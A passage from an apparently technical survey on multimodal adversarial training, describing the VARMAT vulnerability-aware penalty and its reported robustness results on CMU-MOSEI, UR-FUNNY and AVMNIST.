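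A joint attack on all the inputs needs no more backward passes than an attack on one, because a single pass gives the gradients for every input. In theory, it also covers the other six combinations, since the attacker can leave any input unchanged. But the network trains only on the changes that the search finds, and the results on LiDAR attacks show that joint training can leave a single input poorly protected.

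### Concentrating on the most vulnerable input

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, keep the joint attack but take account of how vulnerable each input is. Their method, VARMAT, works on features, the lists of numbers that represent each input inside the model. If xₘ is the feature list for input m and gₘ is the gradient of the loss with respect to it, they estimate the input's vulnerability as

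‖gₘ‖ · ‖xₘ‖

This is roughly how much the loss rises per unit of attack strength when the attacker may change each feature vector in proportion to its length. For example, if the video and text feature vectors both have length 10 and their gradients have lengths 0.4 and 0.1, a 10% change raises the loss by about 0.4 for video and 0.1 for text.

VARMAT adds β · Σ ‖gₘ‖ to the training loss, where β sets the strength of the penalty. An input with a larger gradient adds more to the penalty, so training acts more strongly on that input. Zhang and colleagues left out the feature lengths because the network could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking its features towards zero.

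Zhang and colleagues combined VARMAT with four fast training methods and tested the combinations on three datasets. CMU-MOSEI (sentiment) and UR-FUNNY (humour) contain video, text and sound, while AVMNIST contains images and sound. The table shows accuracy under a 10-step attack that could change features by up to half their length, with this budget divided among the inputs. The last column gives the largest improvement they report for any method and attack.

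| Dataset | Best without VARMAT | Best with VARMAT | Largest reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-MOSEI | 63.8% | 68.6% | 12.73 points |
| UR-FUNNY | 49.4% | 59.6% | 22.21 points |
| AVMNIST | 1.8% | 11.1% | 11.19 points |

VARMAT's largest gains are over weaker versions of the standard training. It gains between 5 and 10 points over the best standard method, which is still useful because Zhang and colleagues measured a negligible increase in training time. On AVMNIST, the defended model still fails on most attacked examples.

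They also tried simpler shortcuts on CMU-MOSEI. The ranges below cover the four training methods, under the same 10-step attack.

| Strategy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Attack all inputs equally | 55.8% to 63.8% |
| Attack only video, the most vulnerable input | 51.9% to 65.0% |
| Give vulnerable inputs more of the attack budget | 17.5% to 52.1% |
| Penalise only the most vulnerable input | 62.6% to 66.8% |
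| Penalise all inputs (VARMAT) | 65.6% to 68.6% |

Ignoring the less vulnerable inputs during attacks saved no passes compared with a joint attack and lowered accuracy for three of the four methods. Shifting the budget did even worse, although it strengthens attacks on models that are already trained. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a conflict with fast training methods that reuse changes from earlier passes through the data, since the budgets keep shifting. That can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell, from 55.8% to 35.5%, for the one method that doesn't reuse changes.

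All these results concern attacks on features, but a real attacker has to alter the video, sound or text itself. In a rough test with altered inputs, VARMAT's accuracy ranged from 9.6% to 53.7%, depending on the training method. It was lowest for the method with the 12.73-point gain on features. A version that also penalised the feature lengths had scored 72.8% to 75.8% against feature attacks, better than VARMAT, but scored only 2.8% to 29.5% when the inputs were altered. The test allowed changes that no real recording or image could contain, so the exact figures mean little. But the change in ranking shows that feature attacks can be a misleading substitute for attacks on inputs, just as attacks on word vectors can be for attacks on text.

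Other shortcuts remain untested. A trainer could pick one of the seven combinations at random for each update, which would keep the update at 11 passes but give each combination only a seventh of the training. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tried this. MixAT's combination of real rephrasings and vector changes could replace the text search when training a model that also accepts images and sound. Self-distillation might extend to altered pictures and recordings, since its teacher needs only the unaltered input, but Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained and tested it only on text.
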